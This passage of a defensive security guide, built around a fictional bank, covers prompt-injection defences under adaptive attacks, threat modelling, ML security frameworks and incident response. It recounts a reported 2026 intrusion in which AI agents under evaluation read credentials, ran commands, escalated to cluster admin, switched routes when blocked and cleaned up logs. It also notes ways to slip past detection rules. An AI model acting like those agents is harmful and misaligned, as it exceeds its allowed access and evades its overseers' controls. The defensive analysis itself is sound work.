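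### Filtering what a model reads or limiting what it may do

Defences tested only against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt. The Haiku result comes from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study designed to measure this gap. It tested ten defences against prompt injection on agents that carried out tasks such as banking and shopping. The study used both a fixed attack and attacks that a language model revised after learning which earlier versions had worked.

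Some of the defences were filters, which inspect the text an agent is about to read and remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. On GPT-4o-mini, one filter blocked every fixed attack, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. When there was no attack, this filter and another each reduced the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text the agents needed.

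Other defences limited what the agent could do. Progent allows only tool calls that comply with a policy based on the user's request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as the account number for a payment, only if it can trace the value to the user. With either defence, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task, and the task completion rate fell by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, a stricter design, gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

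Filters did worst when the user's request let text written by someone else determine the action. For example, "do everything on my to-do list" doesn't specify an action the way "Change my address to 12 Mill Lane" does. An attacker can add an ordinary-looking item to the list, so a filter has no suspicious instruction to find. Such requests were also more vulnerable with no defence and a fixed attack, when 87.5% of attacks on them succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request.

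Several of the researchers also helped develop ROPE, so they were partly testing their own product. But they had also worked on the filter that let through 28%, and they reported that result prominently. The size of the effect also depends on the model. GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash only 4.6% of adaptive attacks got past the same filter.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also favours limiting what an agent is allowed to do. It treats prompt injection in an agent with tools as a problem of authorisation rather than content. But it warns that most tests of these limits had also used fixed attacks. Ma and colleagues have begun to fill this gap, though they allowed only six rounds of revision for each target, and a patient attacker could try many more.

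The simplest limit for the bank is to give the model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that David C credits to the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The assistant should therefore be unable to open customer records while it reads a stranger's email. When it talks to a logged-in customer, it should see only that customer's accounts, and ordinary code rather than the model should enforce this. Filters are still worth adding if they don't block too much legitimate work, but the design shouldn't depend on them.

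Limiting a model's actions doesn't protect the text it writes. The hidden line in the loan application can work even if the model has no tools, because the applicant only wants a misleading summary. The loan officer should therefore check the important facts in the application itself.

Ordinary code can check some outputs before anyone sees them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, using more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a program to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The attacker learned from its failures, so the attacks were not independent and don't establish the upper limit of about 0.02% on the leak rate that independent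 attacks would.

This kind of check works well when developers can specify exactly what the program should look for. For example, the bank could block any reply containing a phone number that isn't on its own list. That would stop the assistant from giving out the fraudster's number, whether it came from a poisoned ticket, an injected instruction or a tampered template. An attacker might get around this by having the model spell out the digits as words, so the program should look for those too. The approach doesn't work for bad financial advice, because no simple program can recognise it.

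### Can defences against different attacks be combined?

Sharma and colleagues built the Landseer framework to test defences in combination. They found that defences against poisoned data and adversarial examples can work together better or worse depending on when they are applied. Adversarial training conflicted with a defence that removes backdoors after training. When the researchers instead removed outliers from the data before training, protection against both attacks improved markedly.

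The researchers also confirmed earlier findings that adversarial training can conflict with differential privacy, a privacy defence that adds random noise to make it harder to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. One of those earlier studies suggests that adversarial training makes it easier for an attacker to find this out. A team that trains on customer records should therefore repeat its privacy tests after adding adversarial training, even if accuracy has not changed.

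Two defences against the same attack sometimes reinforced each other. Models resisted adversarial examples much better with one defence applied during training and another afterwards than with only one of the two.

All these results come from one small image classifier, ResNet-20, and one dataset of small images, CIFAR-10. Landseer counts a change of more than 2% in a defence's score as a conflict or an improvement, so some of the reported effects may be minor in practice. The experiments included no language models and do not show whether a prompt filter and a limit on actions would interfere with each other.

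## How does a team decide what to protect first and who does it?

The bank can't introduce lock files, signatures, spending caps and prompt-injection tests all in the same month. Threat modelling is a method for deciding what to do first. A team lists what it has to protect, works out who could attack it and with what access, chooses controls and gives each control an owner.

### Building a threat model

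The bank starts by listing its assets. Zhang and colleagues, whose SecMLOps framework includes a worked example for a pedestrian-detection system, sort assets into data, models and algorithms. They say this helped them include an algorithm they might otherwise have overlooked. These categories would miss credentials, such as the training job's cloud login, so the bank should list those separately.

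Next, the team draws how data and commands move through the system and marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where something passes from people or machines the bank trusts less to ones it trusts more. The assistant has at least six: the support form, the download from the model hub, the package installer, the upload from the training job to the registry, the customer's chat window and the link to customer accounts. The upload to the registry is easy to forget because both ends belong to the bank, but the training job may be running a stranger's package.

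For each boundary, the team asks who could misuse it and what access they would need. Many security teams use a list called STRIDE to help identify threats. It stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody logged), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one shouldn't have).

Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to 16 parts of the pedestrian detector, which gave them 96 combinations to rate. They rated only six as highly likely, and five of those concerned the incoming images, so the team knows where to begin. But STRIDE is an awkward fit for machine learning, because none of its six threat categories clearly covers an input that is genuine except for a few pixels. The paper's text describes the deployed detector as at high risk from adversarial examples, while the only high rating in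 the detector's row of the matrix is for denial of service.

Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate because nobody has reliable figures on how often these attacks happen. The bank can't infer much from its size or industry either. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found no link between exposure to attacks and an organisation's size, its field or how long it had used machine learning. However, so few respondents described an attack that the survey could have missed a real link. The bank can only judge likelihood roughly, by how much access an attack requires and whether criminals are already carrying it out.

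### The bank's first six threats

The ratings below are judgements about a fictional bank, and another team could reasonably disagree with them. Writing the reason beside each rating makes the rating easier to debate.

| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | First control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection makes the assistant reveal another customer's data | High: any customer can try | High: a privacy breach | Ordinary code limits the assistant to the logged-in customer's accounts | Assistant's lead developer | Log in as one test customer and request another's records directly, without the model |
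| A thief uses the key to the rented model that grades answers | High: criminals search public code for keys | Medium: a large bill | Hard spending cap | Head of the cloud platform | Set a $5 cap on a test account, exceed it and time how long requests still work |
| A malicious package steals the training job's credentials | Medium: rare, but reaches many users at once | High: leaked tickets | Lock file with hashes | Lead data engineer | Change one hash in a copy of the lock file and check that the installation fails |
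| Poisoned tickets teach the assistant a fraudster's phone number | Medium: needs no special access, but few known cases | High: customers lose money | Hold back tickets that contain unknown phone numbers | Lead data scientist | Add 20 marked tickets to a test copy, some with the digits spelled out, and count how many get through |
| A downloaded model runs hostile code | Low: the bank downloads few models | High: an intruder on the network | Accept only safetensors weights, with custom code turned off | Head of the training platform | Offer the loader a harmless pickle file that prints a word, and check that it refuses |
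| An intruder replaces the approved weights | Low: needs a stolen staff credential | High: every customer gets the altered model | Servers verify the signature at every load | Release manager | Change one byte in a test copy and check that the server won't start |

Where two threats have the same ratings, the bank can begin with the one whose control takes less work. A lock file takes less work than a check on every ticket, so the malicious package comes before the poisoned tickets. The team should also look for controls that help with several threats. Separate accounts for training and release would limit the damage from a malicious package and make it harder to replace the weights. That might justify setting up the accounts early, even though they aren't the first control for either threat.

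The tests matter because a documented control may not work. The test for prompt injection leaves out the model because a refusal by the model wouldn't show whether the code works.

### Who does the work

The owner of each control in the table has to be someone who can change the system concerned. Security staff usually can't rewrite a training job or reconfigure a model server, so they own none of the six controls. Data staff know what a normal ticket looks like and which sources feed the model. Platform staff control the networks, accounts and machines. Security staff know how attackers behave, so they keep the threat model up to date, question the ratings and run the tests. Because they test controls that other staff own, nobody checks their own work.

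The bank should assign each control to a named person rather than a department. Four of the 15 practitioners Bieringer and colleagues interviewed thought attacks were someone else's problem, and if a control belongs to "the AI team", everyone on that team can easily think the same.

Zhang and colleagues divide the work more finely, among eight roles:

- A **business stakeholder** sets the security policy and oversees whether staff follow it.
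- The **solution architect** designs the system and leads the threat modelling.
- **Data scientists** train models to withstand attacks.
- **Data engineers** protect the data as it comes in and is prepared for training.
- **Software engineers** write secure code.
- **DevOps engineers** build security checks into automated releases.
- An **MLOps engineer** coordinates the technical staff and runs the pipeline.
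- The **SecMLOps engineer** tests security, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents.

(The paper's summary table appears to swap the security knowledge that data scientists and data engineers need. The longer role descriptions make more sense.)

They also split up the rating of threats. In their example, the SecMLOps engineer judges how likely a threat is, the architect judges its effect on the system, and the MLOps engineer estimates its effect on operations. The bank could copy this with three people in one meeting. It could also adopt their rule that a data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve each new version of a model.

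A small team won't have eight people to spare. Zhang and colleagues accept that it may have to combine roles, but warn that this weakens the separation of duties. If the bank has to do this, it should at least ensure that the person who trains a model isn't the only one who can release it.

### If the bank rents a model or trains its own

The ranking above is for a bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model. If the bank's assistant sent customers' questions to a vendor's model instead, the last three threats in the table would leave the bank's list, because it would have no training tickets, downloaded weights or registry. The vendor faces its own versions of these threats, and the bank can do little more than ask how the vendor handles them. The threat of poisoned tickets would return if the bank used the vendor's fine-tuning service.

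The stolen key now moves to the top of the list. The bank uses it for every customer conversation rather than a few grading jobs, so the spending cap has to be high enough for a busy day. A thief can spend up to that cap, and reaching it shuts down the assistant. Prompt injection is just as harmful as before, since the customer accounts still belong to the bank, but setting up a cap and a narrower key takes less time than defending against injection. The malicious package stays on the list because the assistant still needs software to call the vendor. The bank would also add the threat that the vendor changes the model without warning and the old test results no longer apply.

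The order changes again if the bank trains a model from scratch. The threat of an open cluster or a malicious package would come first, because the bank would rent far more machines for far longer and could lose much more money. Poisoned data would come second. Most of the text would come from strangers' websites rather than the bank's own customers, and if somebody found the poison afterwards, the bank might have to repeat the entire training run instead of one fine-tuning job. Both threats need attention before training starts, while prompt injection can wait until there is a model to prompt.

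### What the frameworks are for

A team that has drawn up its own list can use the published frameworks to find what it missed.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks is most useful for its vocabulary. The newest version, a draft by Hamin (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks by type of machine learning, lifecycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and includes a glossary. If the bank's data scientists and security staff mean different things by "backdoor", they can use the glossary to agree on a definition. The 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues leaves out ordinary intrusions, so it doesn't cover the stolen key. NIST (2026) released the new draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where most people would say AI.

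MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, covers intrusions as well. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics (an attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining access) and 101 techniques for achieving them, according to a summary of MITRE's data file reproduced in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 170 techniques with sub-techniques included. EC-Council also reports 57 case studies and 35 mitigations, apparently from around the same time. The catalogue has grown quickly from the 66 techniques that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives for September 2025. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so anyone who quotes a count should also give the release.

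Most of the bank's threats are easy to find in ATLAS. The fraudster's tickets come under "Poison Training Data" and the stolen key under "Valid Accounts", while the malicious package and the hostile download both come under "AI Supply Chain Compromise". ATLAS doesn't show which of these the bank is likely to face, but a new filter can help. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the filter, which sorts techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that they work or that attackers use them. Techniques marked "feasible" have worked in a research setting, and the bank could leave those until later.

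ATLAS overlaps heavily with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary networks. CyberDefenders identifies only two tactics as specific to ATLAS: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a substitute model. The overlap has increased since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced AI-focused techniques in the October release of ATT&CK. A security team that already uses ATT&CK can therefore start from what it knows.

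OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of the ten most serious web application risks, publishes similar lists for machine learning and for applications built on language models. They are short enough for a developer to read before a design meeting. But the risks are ranked for a whole industry, and that ranking can't reflect what one company's assistant can do, so the bank shouldn't adopt the order as its own.

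The OpenSSF white paper is more practical. It places risks, controls and open-source tools on a diagram of the lifecycle, and shows which staff are involved at each stage. OpenSSF wrote it partly because its working group believed data scientists know much less about security than software developers do. The paper concentrates on classic machine learning rather than language models, so it suits the bank's payment classifier better than the bank's assistant. It lists risk assessment among the challenges teams face, but a team will still have to assess its own risks.

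Like the OpenSSF paper, SecMLOps assigns work to people across the lifecycle, but it covers policies, approvals and legal compliance in more detail. It discusses language models in only a few pages, with no worked example.

### How SecMLOps was evaluated

Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on the pedestrian detector, using a public dataset of street scenes from 27 cities with 2,975 training images and 500 for validation. The defences were mixing patches of different training images, stopping training early, adversarial training, and distillation, which passes what one model has learned to another. The attacks were poisoned labels, which marked objects such as trees as pedestrians, and adversarial examples made with either the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

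The table gives the miss rate for reasonably large, mostly visible pedestrians, averaged over several permitted levels of false alarms. A lower rate is better.

| Attack | No defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels (10% of the data) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

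The defences clearly helped against these attacks but made the detector perform modestly worse when there was no attack. They also slowed it from 39 to 47 milliseconds per image, which matters in a moving car. Stronger settings had much larger drawbacks. With adversarial training turned up, the model needed 450 passes through the data to settle instead of 290, and its miss rate ended at 23.65% instead of 11.3%, about as bad as the damage poisoning did to the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues also report that early stopping and adversarial training sometimes did as well as or better than all four defences together.

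The experiment didn't test most of the SecMLOps framework, although the results table labels the defended model "SecMLOps". A single engineer could have applied all four defences without a threat model, a policy or people in the other seven roles. Zhang and colleagues describe how the roles worked together on the example, but they don't compare the outcome with that of a team organised differently. The evaluation is therefore evidence for combining defences in one image model, but it is still an open question whether the eight roles make a system safer.

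### Do the frameworks just add checklists?

A security manager could fairly complain that the frameworks create more work than protection. ATLAS alone has about 170 entries, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* advises companies to use it with an OWASP list and NIST's guide to managing AI risk. A team could spend months filling in spreadsheets while its model server is still open to the internet.

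Thoughtworks takes the opposite view in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The consultancy recommends ATLAS because it has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. This finding is based on experience rather than measurement, and Thoughtworks only rates ATLAS as something to "assess". Vectra AI offers a more practical reply, estimating that about 70% of the mitigations in ATLAS correspond to controls that companies already have. The figure is approximate and comes from a security vendor, but it fits the earlier finding that access control, patching and logging still provide much of the protection.

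The complaint is justified when a team starts from the framework and tries to answer every entry. It is much weaker when the team starts from its own diagram, as the bank did, and then spends an hour or two looking through ATLAS for attacks on assets it has. The bank doesn't need to assign an owner or a test to entries about systems it doesn't run. MITRE is also trying to make the catalogue more useful for testing. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, but MITRE had not released them publicly as of May 2026.

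### Do researchers give attackers too much access?

Threat models based on research papers may also exaggerate what attackers can do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI and compared the access these respondents gave outsiders with the access that published attacks require.

Many attacks in research papers required much more access than most respondents gave outsiders. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier review, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack with adversarial examples in 4.1% of cases, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack.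 Of 40 papers on model stealing, only five described attacks that needed fewer than 100 queries. Among respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries and about 16% allowed fewer than 100.

The evaluation of SecMLOps has the same weakness, because it assumes two kinds of access that few real attackers have. The attacker could alter a tenth of the labels and needed the detector's weights to compute the adversarial examples.

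But Grosse and colleagues don't conclude that companies can ignore these attacks. Each of the six types they studied was possible for at least some respondents, and about 16% allowed unlimited queries. Among respondents who said outsiders couldn't access their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where a stranger might have altered it. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else.

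The survey also measured only the access companies knew they were giving, whereas the intruders who entered open Ray clusters had access nobody had meant to grant. Since 2023, research has moved towards weaker attackers, most clearly in the experiments by Souly and colleagues with only 250 poisoned documents. Readers can learn little from the survey about companies that only rent a language model, because the researchers excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT.

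The bank can make the same comparison for its own threat model. For any attack in a research paper, it can look up how much data the attacker altered, how many queries the attack took and whether it required the model's weights, then check each against what an outsider can do at the bank. An attack that requires altering 10% of the support tickets would take thousands of submissions, which somebody should notice. An attack that takes 50,000 queries is realistic if the chat window doesn't limit them, and the bank could make it much harder by adding a limit.

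## How does a team detect and investigate an attack?

Some attacks will get past even a good threat model, so the bank has to notice them, stop them and find out what they changed. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. OpenAI later said that its own models had caused it during an internal evaluation.

### From one dataset to several clusters

Hugging Face runs machines, called workers, that open uploaded datasets and return their first rows on request. On Saturday 11 July, an AI agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a format for large tables of numbers in which one file can point to data stored in another. The uploaded file pointed to files on the worker's disk, and the worker returned their contents as if they were rows of the dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, those files included credentials for Hugging Face's production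 systems.

Later that day, agents exploited a second flaw. A dataset's settings could contain a Jinja template, and the worker evaluated it without restrictions, so the template could run system commands. The agents used this to install a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there.

The agents ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. They then used a worker's credentials to read the secret for a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters, which let them list about 54 destinations. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrative access in several clusters. They also took credentials for the company's private network and used them to bypass the restrictions on its source code.

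According to the security vendor Elastic, one control blocked the agent's first attempt. The agent tried to make a worker request credentials from the cloud provider's internal address, but datasets could fetch data only from approved addresses. The agent then switched to reading local files, which the address list didn't cover.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The improvements it lists include paging a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody responded quickly enough over the weekend.

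To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass credential replacement among the measures that worked. When OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

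Fewer credentials on the workers would have slowed the intruder down. Elastic recommends removing permanent cloud and cluster credentials from machines that process data and giving each cluster its own short-lived credentials.

### How the account changed

Hugging Face published its first account before it had finished investigating. It then published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, and OpenAI's report added more information in August.

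| Question | First account, 16 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How did the intruder get in? | Two ways of running code | One way of reading files, then one of running code |
| When did it happen? | Over a weekend | Recorded actions from 9 to 13 July, with access to Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July |
| Which customer content did it access? | Still under investigation | Solutions to security challenges, in five datasets |
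| Which company data did it access? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Also four private code repositories |
| Did it alter public models or datasets? | No evidence of tampering | No evidence of tampering |

The dates help investigators decide which files to check. On 9 and 10 July, the agent acted mostly outside Hugging Face, on another company's machines that it used as a base. In a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says the agent spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

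Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-made software bundles) were clean, but for the public models it hosts, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. A bank that recorded the hash of its base model before 9 July can determine whether the model has changed since then by comparing that hash with the current file's.

On 13 July the agents also changed a private code repository and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change). Nobody merged or released the change, but the pull request triggered an automated build that ran the agents' code and contacted an outside server. Investigators therefore need to check what each build job could access, even if the company released nothing during the attack.

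### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's replay of the intrusion contains 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a daily breakdown, with 7,677 actions on 11 July, or one every 11 seconds on average. Reading all 17,613 actions at 30 seconds each would take a person about 147 hours.

Hugging Face had language-model agents go through the log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

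The total includes only the actions that investigators could recover. According to the passage on skybrian-links, they worked from the agent's own logs, which it had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. A more careful intruder would not leave such a record. The activities that noze lists for the last day include "cleanup", so the bank should send copies of its logs to a separate system where an intruder who controls the cluster can't delete them.

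Elastic describes several signs that the intruder was a program. The intruder repeated commands that had already worked, and followed skilled steps with malformed or pointless ones. Its searches included the names of the tests it was trying to solve. Elastic advises using these signs as context for other alerts, because a clumsy human can also repeat a command.

### When a hosted model refuses the evidence

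Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which it reached over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

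Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and Boudier (2026) says in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, an article on the company's site, that every company's security team should do so. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits if more companies use them, but the problem it describes is real. A team that discovers the refusals during an attack has to find hardware, download a model and check that it works while the intruder is still active.

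However, running a large model in-house requires expensive hardware that may sit idle for years. Readers of the disclosure disagreed about how much hardware a smaller company would need. One said GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines, but gave no test results. Staff also have to keep the serving software patched, and an intruder who reaches the model can use it too.

A self-hosted model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, for instance through a file name or command in the log. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) warns that AI-based forensic tools can become targets and recommends running them in isolation. The bank should give the model a copy of the log and no credentials, and have it cite the log entry behind every claim so that a person can check it.

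Many incidents are small enough to investigate with ordinary search tools. To find out whether it needs its own model, the bank can send its usual provider a sample log from an old security exercise, with any real credentials removed. If the provider refuses, the bank can ask about approved access for security work or prepare an open-weight model. The bank has the skills because it already runs an open-weight model for its assistant, but it would need a separate machine because the assistant's servers might be part of the incident.

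### Four rules for detecting an intruder

Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products. The table adapts four of the patterns to the bank's machines that process support tickets.

| Signal | What happened at Hugging Face | Rule for the bank | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data worker starts a shell | A template ran system commands | Alert if the ticket job starts a command line or a download tool | A developer fixing a failed job |
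| Unusual credential reads | A dataset exposed the worker's credentials | Alert if a process reads keys that its job doesn't use | An updated library that looks for keys in several places |
| New outbound destinations | Workers sent results to public web services | Alert on the first connection to any new address | A package registry that changes its address |
| Bursts of cluster queries | Agents listed destinations and read stored secrets | Alert if one account reads many secrets within minutes | A backup or inventory tool |

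The first rule suits a machine that only converts data. It would be useless on a Ray cluster like those hijacked in ShadowRay, where users' jobs may routinely start shells. It would also have missed the first successful step at Hugging Face, because the worker read the local files without starting another program. Only a rule that monitors which files a worker opens could have detected that step.

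The third rule could also miss an attack, because the agents exchanged commands and results through a dataset on Hugging Face, a site that many data jobs connect to every day. The bank could add an alert for uploads from machines that should only download. It could also look for requests at regular intervals, since a script that checks for commands every five seconds makes 17,280 requests a day.

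An attacker can avoid triggering the fourth rule by reading secrets slowly. Monitoring denied requests also helps, because a working job rarely makes requests it lacks permission for. Some of the agents' requests to list more of a cluster or read its secrets were denied, and Elastic has rules that detect such denials.

Elastic also advises against exempting a program from the rules just because the company trusts it. The workers at Hugging Face were legitimate programs, and the attacker's commands ran under their identity. If a build machine installs packages all day, staff can silence the package-installation alert for that machine and keep the alerts about credentials.

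Elastic sells the product and chose the rules after the attack was public, so its mapping isn't an independent test. The company doesn't claim complete coverage. It replayed the intrusion with mock data based on published reports to show how its Attack Discovery tool combines alerts. The replay can show that the tool groups the right alerts when it receives them, but not how often the rules would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm.

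Combining alerts can greatly reduce the number of false ones. Suppose a company has 200 data workers, and each of the four rules has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any worker on any day. If the alarms are independent, about eight workers a day will trigger at least one rule:

200 × (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 7.9

The chance that one worker triggers two or more rules on the same day is about 0.06%, so across 200 workers it happens about once every eight days. In practice, false alarms are less independent than in this estimate, because a software update may start a shell and contact a new address at the same time.

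The bank could therefore page someone at night when two rules fire on the same worker, and leave most single alerts until morning. A single alert should be enough to page someone if anything reads a credential that no job should ever touch. The bank can test all this with harmless actions, such as starting a shell that prints a word or reading a fake key that staff have planted, and should run at least one test on a Saturday night.

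### Logs that reveal manipulation

None of these rules would detect the fraudster's support tickets. To investigate manipulation, the bank needs a record of the assistant's inputs and outputs.

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is the most detailed current guidance on this. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it on 18 November 2025. (The framework's approval line gives the year as 2026, which is a misprint.) It applies NIST's 2025 guide to incident response to AI systems. For each request, it recommends logging these details, among others:

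- the time, the user or program that made the request, and a session number that links it to related events
- the full prompt and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions
- the model's name and version
- any documents the model retrieved and any tools it used
- the exact output

The exact output matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. If a customer complains that the assistant gave out a fraudster's phone number, staff may be unable to reproduce the answer, but they can look it up in the log, find which version of the model produced it and check whether the number came from a retrieved document. The framework also recommends tracking which users' inputs go into later training data, which would let the bank trace the number to the tickets that contained it.

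The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that storage is limited and advises teams to decide at the design stage how long to keep each record. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day at 5 kilobytes each, a year's logs take up only about 18 gigabytes. For a bank, privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because the logs contain whatever customers typed. The bank should limit who can read the logs and delete them on a fixed schedule, but 30 days would be too short to investigate poisoned data that entered the training set three months ago.

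The framework also recommends monitoring for gradual drift in a model's inputs and outputs, though this would miss a good backdoor.

### Stopping an attack without destroying the evidence

The framework advises responders to make forensic copies, including of the model's weights, before they contain an attack. Otherwise, once they rebuild a server, investigators may be unable to tell whether someone had altered the model on it. But copying delays containment, and at the agents' pace on 11 July, a 30-minute delay would have let them take about 160 more actions.

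The bank can usually avoid this choice by disconnecting a compromised machine from the network but leaving it switched on. This stops an intruder from reaching other systems through it and preserves what is in its memory and on its disk. Staff can cancel stolen credentials at the same time and make the copies afterwards. They should record each step, because an investigator may need to tell the responders' changes from the intruder's.

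If someone manipulates the assistant through its inputs, the team may not need to disconnect a server. The framework recommends disabling an agent's tools, clearing a model's stored memory, or quarantining the documents a model retrieves. The bank could remove the assistant's access to customer accounts within minutes and let it keep answering general questions.

Someone must have the authority to do this at any hour. In the framework's example, an AI engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for the decision. The team consults legal staff because a leak of personal data through a model can trigger the same reporting deadlines as any other breach. The bank should name a deputy for each role and decide in advance which actions can go ahead before legal staff are consulted.

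### Which models can the bank still trust?

After an ordinary break-in, a company can reinstall its software from clean copies. A model trained during the break-in is harder to deal with, because altered data may have changed its weights invisibly. Even after the intruder has gone, the same data can damage later models that are trained on it.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends rolling back to a secure version, retraining from trusted baselines and validating the result before release. Its sample playbook for poisoned data ends when a person has reviewed the suspicious records, so a team still has to work out which of its models are affected. If the live assistant is in doubt, the bank should first switch to a version from well before the intrusion. It can then sort the others in this order:

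1. **Date the intrusion.** Use the earliest time at which the intruder could have had access, which may be long before the first alert. If the logs don't go back far enough, start from the last date on which staff can show that the systems were clean.
2. **List what the intruder could have changed.** This includes the tickets, training code, packages, base model, test data, stored weights and signing keys.
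3. **Check the stored weights.** Compare each model's hash with a record that the intruder couldn't have edited. A model that someone finished before the intrusion and that still matches is as trustworthy as it was before.
4. **Check the ingredients of later models.** Compare the dataset version, code, packages and base model with trusted hashes. Withdraw the model if something doesn't match or has no record.
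5. **Check where the training ran.** If the intruder could have controlled the machine, withdraw the model even if every hash matches. A program on that machine could have altered the data in memory, or the weights before anyone computed their hash.
6. **Compare behaviour.** Give each remaining model the same questions as the last trusted version, and withdraw it if it differs in a way nobody can explain.
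7. **Retrain.** Use the last trusted dataset, on rebuilt machines with new credentials.

Suppose an intruder could change the bank's training data from 3 to 9 March. The bank's records might lead to these decisions:

| Version | History | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Trained in February, and the weights still match their hash | Keep it and use it for the rollback |
| 8 | Trained on 5 March on a machine the intruder controlled | Withdraw and retrain |
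| 9 | Trained on 6 March on a machine the intruder couldn't reach, and everything matches | Keep it if the behavioural comparison finds nothing |
| 10 | Trained on 20 March on tickets that somebody altered on 4 March | Withdraw, restore the old tickets and retrain |
| 11 | Trained in April on clean tickets and conversations saved from version 8 | Withdraw, remove the conversations and retrain |

Versions 10 and 11 are the easiest to miss, because the bank trained both after the intruder had left. To find them, it needs a record of which data each version used. It also needs a record of copies, because if somebody made a smaller, quantised copy of version 8 for a branch office, the bank has to remove that too.

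The behavioural comparison can reveal tampering but can't rule it out. Two versions trained on different tickets will always differ a little, so reviewers should look for differences that cluster around one topic, such as lost cards. If they know which records the intruder altered, they can write questions about those records and look for the planted answer. If they don't, the comparison may miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which is why it comes after the checks on data and machines.

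The team could also repeat version 8's training on a clean machine and compare the weights. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had interfered, but a mismatch would prove little, because rounding can change the weights slightly, as it did in Liu and Tsai's converted model files.

The bank only has to repeat one fine-tuning run, so it should retrain whenever it has a serious doubt about the model. Retraining costs much more for a company that trains models from scratch, but it can reduce that cost by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, if the checkpoint and its hash are both older than the intrusion. Without such a checkpoint, it must either pay for a full retraining or use a model it can't fully trust and strictly limit what the model may do.

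Rolling back also has drawbacks. Version 7 lacks information about the bank's newest products, and it may have a flaw that staff fixed in version 8. The bank should check its list of past fixes before it switches, and add a filter or restriction for any old problem that returns.

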